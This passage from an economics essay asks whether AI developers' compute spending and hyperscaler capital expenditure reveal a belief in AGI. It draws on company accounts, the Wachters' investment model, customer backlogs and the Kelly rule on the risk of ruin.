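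Companies behind the frontier might spend less on experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu did not think three companies were enough to settle the question. Their percentages are shares of dollars spent. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending.

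MiniMax's accounts also contain some evidence of a link between training spending and revenue. Its video model, Hailuo 02, took about 40 per cent of its spending on final training runs in 2025, and the Hailuo products brought in about a third of its revenue. Denain and Wu remark that developers tend to spend more on training models that matter more commercially. We would expect this if revenue guided training budgets, at least at a company that spends $141 million a year on research compute and has little hope of being the first to build AGI.

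Anthropic's figures are more recent and come from its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Research and development compute therefore cost more than $4.45 billion in six months, or more than about $5.9 billion if it included everything not used to serve customers. Four final training runs at $225 million each would have cost $900 million, at most about a fifth of the research and development compute bill.

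Some of this research would happen even at a company that did not expect AGI, and some does not make models more capable. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Another 12 per cent went to research that AI systems carried out themselves.

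### What the developers' accounts show

Until recently, almost everything outsiders knew about developers' spending came from leaked projections. Anthropic published its first full accounts on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter figures a week later.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Third-quarter operating costs were therefore about $17.5 billion, of which computing made up 56 per cent. Staff cost another $1.7 billion, mostly paid in shares, and $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

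Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to its spending. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that arose because the company's value rose, which made its convertible notes (debts that lenders can exchange for shares) more valuable too. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, a newsletter post about the prospectus, that this part of the loss took no cash out of the company. The operating loss over the same period was only $693 million.

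That operating loss is much smaller than Anthropic's training spending. If Anthropic had stopped all research and training in the first half of 2026 and earned the same revenue, it would have made an operating profit of at least $3.8 billion. It could not have done this for long, since customers would have moved to competitors with better models. But by 2026 Anthropic was choosing to spend money on training that it could have kept, whereas a year or two earlier it had depended on investors for almost all its training money. Its operating loss in 2025 was $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*).

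OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but journalists obtained its audited accounts for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. About $17 billion of the costs, close to half, were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

The reported figures do not separate research from serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 compute bill of about $17 billion. This matches the reported figures partly by coincidence, because OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue and buys computing from other companies. If research and training took the same share of the bill as in 2024, about 74 per cent, OpenAI spent around $12.5 billion on them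 in 2025.

The other large developers' spending is harder to separate from that of their owners. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of SpaceX. SpaceX has built very large data centres and rents some of the capacity to other companies, so the cost of those data centres overstates what it spends on its own models. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory share computing with search, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI could only narrow DeepMind's computing at the end of 2025 to the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips.

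### Spending compared with revenue

If developers spent a fixed share of their revenue on training, the ratio of training spending to revenue would be stable. The best long series available covers total compute spending rather than training alone. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute bill at $433 million in 2023. TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026) reports $7.3 billion for 2025. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 in the table below follow from Anthropic's half-year total and Parekh's ratio for the second quarter.

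| Developer and period | Revenue | Compute bill | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.59 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $0.48 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |
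| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $6.8 billion | $1.84 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $17 billion | about $1.30 |

The ratio is not stable. Anthropic's fell by a factor of more than 20 between 2023 and the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's fell by almost a third in a year.

Training spending alone must also have fallen a great deal relative to revenue. At Anthropic, it was between 27 and 55 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. The lower figure assumes that research took just over half of the compute bill, and the higher one assumes that it took all of it. In the first quarter of 2025, the whole compute bill was $2.51 per dollar of revenue. The training ratio could have been the same then only if research took at most 22 per cent of that bill, which is very unlikely for a company that had only $376 million in quarterly revenue. At OpenAI, training spending was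 $1.35 per dollar of revenue in 2024 and, if the 74 per cent share held, about 96 cents in 2025.

So developers do not spend a constant fraction of each year's revenue on training. They could still be spending in proportion to the revenue they expect later. Anthropic's 2023 compute bill was larger than its 2024 revenue, while its 2025 bill was less than a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic based its 2025 spending on expected sales, either sales turned out to be far higher than it expected or it could not buy as much computing as it wanted.

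The quarterly figures fit a company catching up with unexpected demand. Revenue grew 144 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the compute bill grew only about 63 per cent. In the next quarter, revenue grew 47 per cent and the bill 78 per cent. Epoch AI also attributes Anthropic's recent purchases to fast-growing demand for its models. But customer demand directly explains only the part of the bill spent on serving customers, which was less than a third in the first half of the year.

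In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50 per cent and Anthropic made no such purchases in the second quarter, all of the third quarter's compute would have cost $8.2 billion at long-term prices, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the same as in the second quarter. Anthropic may therefore have been paying more for each chip without using more chips per dollar of sales. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

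You's estimate of growth over the whole period is easier to interpret. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. Computing budgets grew steadily, but more slowly than sales. This could be because developers were following a long-run plan based on the value of AGI, because suppliers could only build data centres so quickly, or because investors would only provide so much money in the early years.

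### Hyperscaler capex

Hyperscalers' capital spending was about $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. In July 2026 the four largest spenders expected to spend roughly $735 billion to $750 billion combined that year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports spending of $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about as much as in all of 2022. Epoch AI's trend line pointed to $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

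Estimates for the same year differ because people count different companies and different things. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) estimated nearly $700 billion. Some totals include Oracle, while others cover only Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its guidance has to be converted before it can be added to the others'. Microsoft also counts the full value of finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases, when they begin, while Meta counts only each year's repayments. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery equipment.

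The same chips also appear in capex and in a developer's compute bill at different times. Suppose Amazon buys $10 billion of chips in 2026, expects them to last five years and rents them to Anthropic for $3 billion a year. Amazon's capex for 2026 is $10 billion, but it deducts only $2 billion a year from its profits, because it spreads the cost over the life of the chips (*depreciation*). Anthropic records a cost of $3 billion a year. Adding Amazon's capex to Anthropic's bill would count part of the same computing twice. Even if Anthropic used all the chips for training, Amazon's capex would be more than three times Anthropic's training spending that year.

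The hyperscalers' totals can also miss computing that developers use. In October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. That $63 billion deal will not appear in any hyperscaler's capex.

No hyperscaler publishes how much of its capex is for training frontier models, but the share is probably small. If Anthropic's bill for the last quarter of 2026 matches the third quarter's, it will spend about $29 billion on computing this year. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to about $79 billion, or 11 per cent of the four companies' planned capex. That total includes the cost of serving the two developers' customers. Their share of new capacity is higher than 11 per cent, because capex during a fast expansion runs well ahead of each year's rental payments. But it would have to be several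 times higher for the two largest independent developers to account for most of the spending.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from the number of chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing, and most of the world's AI computing probably did not go to frontier developers. Hyperscalers also use chips to rank advertisements and search results, run AI features in their own products and rent computing to thousands of other businesses. Some capex pays for land, buildings and power connections rather than computing. Axios reported that even record capex was not buying enough computing to meet demand.

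Most of this spending therefore has an ordinary commercial explanation. A company could build these data centres because it expects cloud customers to rent them, without having any view about AGI. Dividing $740 billion by an estimate of AGI's value would not measure how seriously hyperscalers take AGI. However, the data centres also make larger training runs possible, so a company that expected AGI would have another reason to own them.

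### Why single runs have not kept pace

Until about 2025, the cost of the largest training runs grew faster than hyperscaler capex in percentage terms. GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million in 2023 and GPT-4.5 roughly $400 million two years later, a fivefold increase, while hyperscaler capex grew about two and a half times between 2022 and 2025. In dollars, capex grew by hundreds of billions and the cost of the largest run by hundreds of millions.

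Since then, the pattern seems to have reversed. Capex is on course to almost double between 2025 and 2026. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI, each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the previous one, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The exceptions could be much larger, so the largest runs may still be growing quickly, but many frontier models clearly did not need a bigger run.

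Developers could afford larger runs than these. If Anthropic spent two thirds of its third-quarter compute bill on research and training, that was about $6.6 billion, enough to pay for a run of around 3 × 10^27 operations, about 30 times the size of the runs Kaplan described. Such a run would be difficult in practice, because Anthropic uses several kinds of chips, probably spread over many sites. But the company could surely have trained its ordinary models with two or three times as much compute if it had thought that was the best use of the money.

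Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have produced most of the recent growth in capabilities. Developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so Kaplan still called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer maximising its expected payoff should divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on experiments improves its chances as much as the last dollar spent on the final run. If experiments have become more productive, it should shift money towards them. So a modest final run isn't evidence that a developer expects little from AGI, nor is $740 billion of data centres evidence that hyperscalers expect a lot.

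This also affects forecasts that assume the hypothesis. In Davidson's worked example, a millionfold increase in effective compute takes about 17 years if spending stops growing but algorithms keep improving at the same rate. But if most training spending pays for the experiments that improve algorithms, algorithmic progress would probably slow when spending stops growing. If it fell from 40 per cent a year to 20, the same increase would take about 23 years.

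## Whether spending reveals belief in AGI

A company that pays $1 billion for a data centre presumably expects to earn more than $1 billion from it. Economists use the term *revealed preference* for inferring what people believe or want from what they choose to do. Anyone who concludes from hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending that the technology companies must expect AGI is making this kind of inference informally. Inferring the expected payoff from the spending relies on the expected-payoff hypothesis, so it fails wherever the hypothesis fails.

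*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) formally infers beliefs about AI from spending. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, estimated that AI would have to become about 2.7 times more productive for the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to pay off.

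### How the calculation works

The Wachters assume that each extra chip a company buys earns less than the one before, and that the company stops buying when the next chip would not pay for itself. In their model, AI equipment loses a quarter of its value every year and investors require a 15 per cent return, so a dollar of equipment must earn 40 cents a year. If AI becomes more productive, every chip earns more, and the company buys more chips until the return on the next one falls back to 40 cents on the dollar. A company whose productivity doubles wants exactly twice as much equipment, so the growth in productivity can be inferred from the growth in the stock of equipment. The required return does not affect this calculation because it is the same before and after.

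The estimate is

(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 620 is the five companies' stock of equipment before the boom, in billions of dollars. The Wachters assume that the companies' 2022 capex of $155 billion only replaced the quarter of the stock that wore out that year, so the stock was $155 billion divided by 0.25. The 2,452 is capex for 2024 to 2027: $226 billion, $381 billion, a forecast $755 billion and an estimated $1,090 billion. The 0.75 is the share of the old stock that survives the first year, which the companies do not have to buy again. The 1.75 is one purchase of the whole new stock plus three years of replacing a quarter of it.

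With a boom of 2.7, the companies want about $1.67 trillion of equipment. They still have $465 billion of it, so they buy $1.2 trillion in 2024 and then about $417 billion a year, for a total of roughly $2.45 trillion. If they had kept spending $155 billion a year, the formula would give exactly 1, meaning no boom.

Actual spending rose every year instead of jumping in 2024 and then falling back. This affects the estimate because equipment bought in 2027 has had no time to wear out, so more of the money adds to the stock. In slides accompanying the paper, Wachter and Wachter calculate that the boom would have to be between 3.4 and 5.0 if the companies did most of their catching up at the end.

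Other changes lower the estimated boom. If the equipment loses only 15 per cent of its value a year, the estimate is 2.2. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion was a forecast or estimate when the paper came out, and if capex in 2027 only matched 2026, the estimate would be 2.4. So far the forecasts look too low, at least for Alphabet. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that the company expects to spend $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, while the Wachters had assumed $180 billion and $255 billion.

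### The assumptions behind it

In the Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter agreed that the rationality of these investments was an "a priori assumption". She defended it by saying that America's largest companies had allocated capital quite successfully for about 20 years. The host, Teddy Downey, replied that they had grown largely by buying competitors, and that Meta had a poor record with its own new projects. Meta's virtual reality division had lost more than $70 billion since late 2020, according to TrendForce's *Hyperscalers Ramp Up Capex Amid AI Boom, Risks Lurk* (2025). So a company can allocate capital well on average and still lose an enormous amount on one idea.

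Managers can also spend too little, stopping before the break-even point because they are cautious or want to limit supply to protect a monopoly. In either case, the same capex would imply a larger boom than the Wachters' figure.

The total is also misleading if the companies have incompatible plans. Suppose customers will need $1 trillion of data centres, and each of the five companies expects to win 40 per cent of the business. Together they build $2 trillion, twice what any of them thinks the market needs. The Wachters acknowledge this problem, citing Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed in 1980 that firms in winner-take-all research races invest more in total than would be best for them jointly.

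The Wachters responded by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied boom was 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, whose capex in 2022 had been only $5 billion. But a company that expects to take customers from its rivals also wants more equipment, even if AI has not improved, and the separate calculations would count that extra demand as productivity.

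The formula does not distinguish better AI from growth in ordinary business. The Wachters' measure of productivity combines technology with the amount of labour in the AI sector, and it would also include anything else that made more equipment worth owning. If there had been no AI boom and ordinary business had raised capex by 15 per cent a year from 2022, the five companies would have spent about $1.02 trillion between 2024 and 2027, and the formula would have given a productivity boom of 1.4. The 2022 figure also creates an error in the other direction, because it includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI. If this spending made up half of the total and stayed constant, the boom in AI would be about 4.4.

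The estimate therefore depends heavily on what would have happened without AI. But ordinary growth would have to be implausibly fast to explain a sevenfold rise in capex in five years, so the companies probably believe AI has made computing much more valuable.

### How far the implied boom is from AGI

Even if the 2.7 figure is right, it is not evidence of belief in AGI, because it applies only to AI businesses, which produced about 3 per cent of output before the boom. With the extra productivity they would produce 8 per cent, and GDP in 2030 would be about 5 per cent higher than otherwise. Jessica Wachter compared the annual gain to that of the information technology boom of the 1990s.

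The Wachters compare their figure with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects AI to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". They interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times what the AI sector would produce after the boom that the spending implies.

The Wachters allow for such outcomes by assuming a 50 per cent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and the same chance of one in 2030.

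| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI productivity compared with before the boom | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25 per cent | 2.7 times | 8 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Transformative | 1 | 50 per cent | 7.2 times | 19 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Singularity | 2 | 25 per cent | 19.5 times | 39 per cent | 58 per cent |

The Wachters chose 50 per cent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether something will happen, and pointed to the wide spread of AGI forecasts. They did not derive it from capex. They limited it to two years because a permanent 50 per cent chance would make the companies infinitely valuable. So the investment data supports only the first row of the table, and the other rows show what would follow if the Wachters' guesses about later years were right. Even the singularity scenario is below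 Amodei's forecast by about one boom.

The Wachters also assume that spending up to 2027 responds to a boom that has already happened, and that there is almost no chance of another. But the companies could be spending partly because they expect another. In the Wachters' model, a 50 per cent chance of a 2.7-fold jump the following year raises the optimal stock of equipment by 78 per cent.

Under the formula for the best stock of equipment, many different beliefs fit the same spending. Companies could want 2.7 times as much equipment because they believe AI has become 1.9 times as productive and has an even chance each year of another such jump. They would want the same amount if they believed AI had not improved at all but had an even chance of becoming 4.9 times as productive next year, or a 2 per cent chance of a 330-fold jump. Total capex would be the same in each case, although the last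 is something like a belief in AGI and the first is not.

### Contracts with customers

Customer contracts show how much of the capex ordinary demand might explain. In the third quarter of 2025, the *backlog* (contracted revenue for services not yet delivered) was $200 billion at Amazon's cloud business, $155 billion at Google Cloud, $392 billion at Microsoft and $455 billion at Oracle, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025).

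Google Cloud's backlog then grew by 55 per cent in one quarter, to $240 billion (Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*), and reached $460 billion by March 2026, close to the $500 billion of capex that Alphabet plans for 2026 and 2027 together. The two figures are not directly comparable, because backlog is revenue and not profit, customers pay it over many years, and Alphabet also builds data centres for its own products. But the backlog makes the capex look much less speculative.

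Current sales also support the build-out. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion. Its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said that Google's own AI chips had more than 100 significant customers and that demand came from banks and other large businesses as well as AI laboratories.

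This is roughly what we should see if the Wachters' boom is real. Jessica Wachter said that the companies' earnings would have to rise by about as much as their productivity by 2030. Earnings at Alphabet's cloud business rose that much in a year, although Alphabet's total operating income rose by only 30 per cent.

Two AI developers account for most of the value of the largest AI computing contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists signed contracts, counting those with a cap at their maximum value. OpenAI has signed for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. Microsoft is the third-largest buyer, at $70.9 billion. Oracle's contracts on the list, worth about $300 billion, are all with OpenAI.

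Much of Anthropic's share is hard to cancel. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computing: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and about $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic can end a contract if the supplier seriously breaches it. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

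Even if the hyperscalers are relying on contracts, someone has to believe that the developers can pay. Anthropic's computing contracts are worth about ten times its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's about 15 times its own. Believing that they can pay does not require a belief in AGI. If Anthropic's contracts lasted ten years on average, they would cost $67 billion a year. If the company kept spending 58 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, it would need about $116 billion a year in revenue, 70 per cent more than its annualised third-quarter figure. With five-year contracts it would need $232 billion, more than three times that figure. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in 2025, so it could plausibly expect to reach either level.

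Investors seem to understand that the value of a backlog depends on the customer's ability to pay. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, when many investors had heard about $70 billion. The two figures differed because sales through cloud partners were counted differently. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) records that shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 8 per cent that day and Oracle's fell 6 per cent, though the timing does not prove that the report caused the falls.

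A backlog of customer contracts cannot explain Meta's spending. The Wachters based their 2027 estimates for the other four companies partly on such contracts, but for Meta they had only its own plans and spending record. Meta's capex was $39 billion in 2024 and is forecast to reach $135 billion in 2026, about the same proportional increase as Alphabet's. This shows that a company can expand just as fast without outside customers committed to paying for it, but it doesn't prove that Meta is betting on AGI, because Meta can also use AI to improve its advertising.

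### The fear of falling behind

Executives have also given a more defensive reason for the spending. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that investing too little in AI was much riskier for the company than investing too much, partly because it could find other uses for spare data centres. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg accepted that Meta might waste a couple of hundred billion dollars, but thought it would be worse to build too slowly and be unprepared if superintelligence arrived early. A month later, according to TrendForce, he told investors that a "significantly larger investment" was "very likely to be profitable".

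By 2026, executives' stated reasons had more to do with customers. In February, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the company's $200 billion of capex to strong demand and an expected "strong long-term return on invested capital". In July, Pichai (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) credited an 82 per cent rise in cloud revenue to demand for AI infrastructure and products. Executives have an incentive to give investors whichever explanation sounds best at the time, so these statements are weak evidence of their motives.

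A company that fears building too little can still be maximising its expected payoff. For example, it might think that it will need between 100 and 200 data centres, with every number equally likely. If each missing data centre costs it four times as much as each unused one, it should build 180, enough to cover demand 80 per cent of the time, even though it expects to need only 150 on average. An economist who assumed that the company built only what it expected to need would wrongly conclude that its forecast was 180. High capital spending might therefore reflect the cost of a shortage more than a belief that AI will be enormously valuable.

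But a company could also be following a rule that ignores probability. Suppose building early wastes $200 billion if AGI comes late, while building late costs $1 trillion if AGI comes early. A company that maximises its expected payoff should build early only if it thinks the chance of early AGI is more than one in six. A company that follows *minimax regret* picks the option whose worst mistake is smallest, so it builds early however unlikely early AGI is. Neither Pichai nor Zuckerberg attached a probability to the danger in those remarks, so the remarks would fit either rule. The two companies would spend differently only if early AGI came to look very unlikely, in which case the payoff maximiser would cut its budget and the other would not.

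### Forecasts from the companies that spend

Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing the most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts. The spending and the forecasts can therefore reinforce each other without anyone learning anything new, yet observers often treat them as separate evidence that AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues also note that a few very rich companies have few other investments as attractive. Some of the spending may therefore reflect who holds the money more than what they believe about AGI.

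The Wachters' work also has this problem. They check their scenarios against forecasts by Amodei and by Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. They base part of their figure for Amazon's 2027 capex on Anthropic's agreement to use up to five gigawatts of Amazon's chips. Amodei's optimism can therefore appear as a public forecast, then as an Anthropic contract and then as Amazon's capex, and a careless reader would count one person's belief as three pieces of evidence. Microsoft has likewise committed $13 billion to OpenAI, which has committed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

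A shared forecast can come true because people act on it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Chipmakers later planned around it because they expected their rivals to keep up. If AI companies treat each other's AGI forecasts the same way, their spending would be a response to a shared belief but poor evidence that the belief is correct.

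### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different responses to news.

| Event | Capex follows contracts | Capex matches rivals | Capex follows the expected value of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company signs large new contracts | Rises | No change | Little change |
| A rival raises its budget | No change | Rises | Rises or falls |
| Researchers make unexpected progress towards AGI | No change until customers order more | No change until rivals react | Rises |

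In a Tullock contest, a company maximising its expected payoff raises its spending as its rival does, until the rival is spending a quarter of the prize's value. Beyond that point it cuts back because winning has become too expensive. A company that simply matches its rivals would keep spending more. Raising spending in response to a rival therefore fits both explanations, while deliberately cutting it would be better evidence that the company is maximising its payoff.

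Capex announcements so far do not distinguish between the three explanations. In late October 2025, Alphabet raised its forecast for the year for the third time, Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft reported quarterly capex of $34.9 billion when analysts had expected $30 billion. The companies reported earnings at almost the same time, and all were seeing strong demand, watching one another and reading the same news about AI. After Oracle reported its huge backlog that September, its three larger rivals soon publicised their own backlogs, but S&P Global's account shows them competing over announcements, not necessarily over budgets.

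Budgets can also change because equipment prices change. Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion in April and attributed the increase mostly to higher component prices. A study that treated the increase as a response to a rival or a new model would be wrong, since Meta would have been paying more for much the same equipment.

Maria Cecilia Bustamante and Laurent Frésard (2021) found that American firms tend to invest more when others in their product market do, especially in concentrated markets. They used a statistical method designed to separate this effect from shocks that hit every firm at once. Their explanation was that managers are unsure about future demand and treat rivals' investment as information about it. If hyperscalers behave this way, their capital spending reflects fewer independent beliefs than there are companies. However, the effect was stronger for smaller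 firms with less precise information, which does not describe Alphabet or Microsoft.

How a company allocates its computing might reveal more about its belief in AGI than its total budget does. According to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of Alphabet's July 2026 earnings call, management gives AGI development first claim on the company's computing, ahead of Search, YouTube and cloud customers. Google also rents capacity from companies such as SpaceX to serve large customers, although this costs more in the short term. Google pays this extra cost to keep its own chips for AGI development. The extra cost would be a better measure of what Google thinks AGI is worth than its $200 billion of capex, except that Google already sells the models it trains on those chips.

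## Why a favourable bet is not taken at full size: the risk of ruin

The formula for a developer's best budget left out companies' desire to avoid bankruptcy, which can make them spend far less than the expected value of AGI would justify. In a podcast interview in early 2026, Dario Amodei guessed that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and expected AI to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. Anthropic still ordered much less computing power than those forecasts implied, because Amodei thought that being wrong by one year could destroy the company.

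The *risk of ruin* is the chance that a loss ends the firm and, with it, all its later opportunities. A company that loses half its money on a failed model can try again with the other half, but if it loses everything, it cannot, however good its next idea is.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose a bet has a 20 per cent chance of making a $20 profit on each dollar staked, and otherwise loses the dollar. The expected profit is 0.2 × $20 − 0.8 × $1, or $3.20 per dollar, so a gambler who cared only about expected value would stake everything. If the gambler did this ten times, the expected final wealth would be about 1.7 million times the starting sum, but the chance of having any money left would be about one in ten million.

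In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of wealth a gambler should stake to make it grow as fast as possible over many bets. If p is the chance of winning and b is the profit per dollar from a win, the share is

f = p − (1 − p)/b

A win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the average growth rate is p·ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f), and Kelly's formula gives the f that maximises this rate. In the example, f is 0.2 − 0.8/20, or 16 per cent.

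A gambler who starts with $100, stakes 16 per cent of their current wealth on each of ten bets and wins two would end up with about $437. Staking half each time would leave them with $47, even though every bet was very favourable. In this example, repeatedly staking more than about 43 per cent shrinks the gambler's wealth in the long run.

The table shows how the stake changes with the size of the prize when the chance of winning stays at 20 per cent.

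| Profit per dollar if the bet wins | Expected profit per dollar | Kelly stake, as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.20 | 4 per cent |
| $10 | $1.20 | 12 per cent |
| $20 | $3.20 | 16 per cent |
| $200 | $39.20 | 19.6 per cent |
| $2,000 | $399.20 | 19.96 per cent |

The stake, as a share of wealth, never exceeds p, the chance of winning. Once the prize is large, making it larger has almost no effect on the stake, while the chance of winning still matters a great deal. With a profit of $20 per dollar staked, doubling the chance from 20 to 40 per cent raises the stake from 16 to 37 per cent. Doubling the prize instead raises expected winnings by the same amount but raises the stake only to 18 per cent. A company that followed the rule would therefore base its budget on its confidence and its wealth, rather than spend in proportion to the expected payoff. A rival with the same beliefs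 and ten times the money would spend ten times as much.

Building AGI is a slightly different bet, because spending more raises the chance of winning and leaves the prize the same, but caution has a similar effect. On the square-root curve we used earlier, a developer that ignores the risk of ruin should spend $25 billion for a $1 trillion prize and $2.5 trillion for a $10 trillion prize. A developer with $100 billion that is as cautious as Kelly's gambler should spend about $1.5 billion for the smaller prize and about $5 billion for the larger one.

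### When the rule fits a company

Shareholders who own many companies have less reason to be cautious. Imagine an investor with equal stakes in 100 companies, each of which bets all its money on a separate project with a 20 per cent chance of a twentyfold profit. About 20 will win, and the investor's money will grow roughly fourfold. The chance that all 100 fail is about one in five billion. This investor would want every company to bet everything, and a manager who staked only 16 per cent would give up most of the investor's expected gain.

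This argument requires the companies' bets to be independent, and AI bets are not. If demand for AI disappoints, OpenAI, Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia will all suffer. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that South Korea's main share index fell 5.2 per cent and Japan's 2.7 per cent on news of OpenAI's slow sales. OpenAI was not the only cause, because the head of Nvidia had a difficult hearing in the US Senate the day before. But an investor could not have avoided the risk just by owning chipmakers in Seoul as well as software companies in California.

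Bankruptcy can also destroy more than the money a company staked. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion as a going concern, and ordering more computing power would add $50 billion to its expected profit but raise its chance of bankruptcy by 10 percentage points. If the company would be worth nothing after bankruptcy, the extra risk costs $100 billion, and even a perfectly diversified shareholder should reject the order. Rejecting it still maximises the company's expected payoff, because that payoff includes the possible loss of its future business.

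The people who decide how much to spend may not be diversified either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Most of their wealth is presumably in Anthropic. They also say they want to influence how AGI arrives, which they could not do if the company went bankrupt.

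The rule is therefore a much better guide to Anthropic than to Meta. Mark Zuckerberg could accept the risk of Meta wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars. Anthropic had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), so a mistake a tenth as large would have used up nearly all of it.

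### Amodei's bankruptcy argument

Developers have to order computing a year or two before they use it. In the interview, Amodei explained the risk using Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion of computing a year to match, committing itself to pay $5 trillion over a five-year contract. But if revenue then came in at $800 billion, Amodei thought nothing could save the company. He thought the same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

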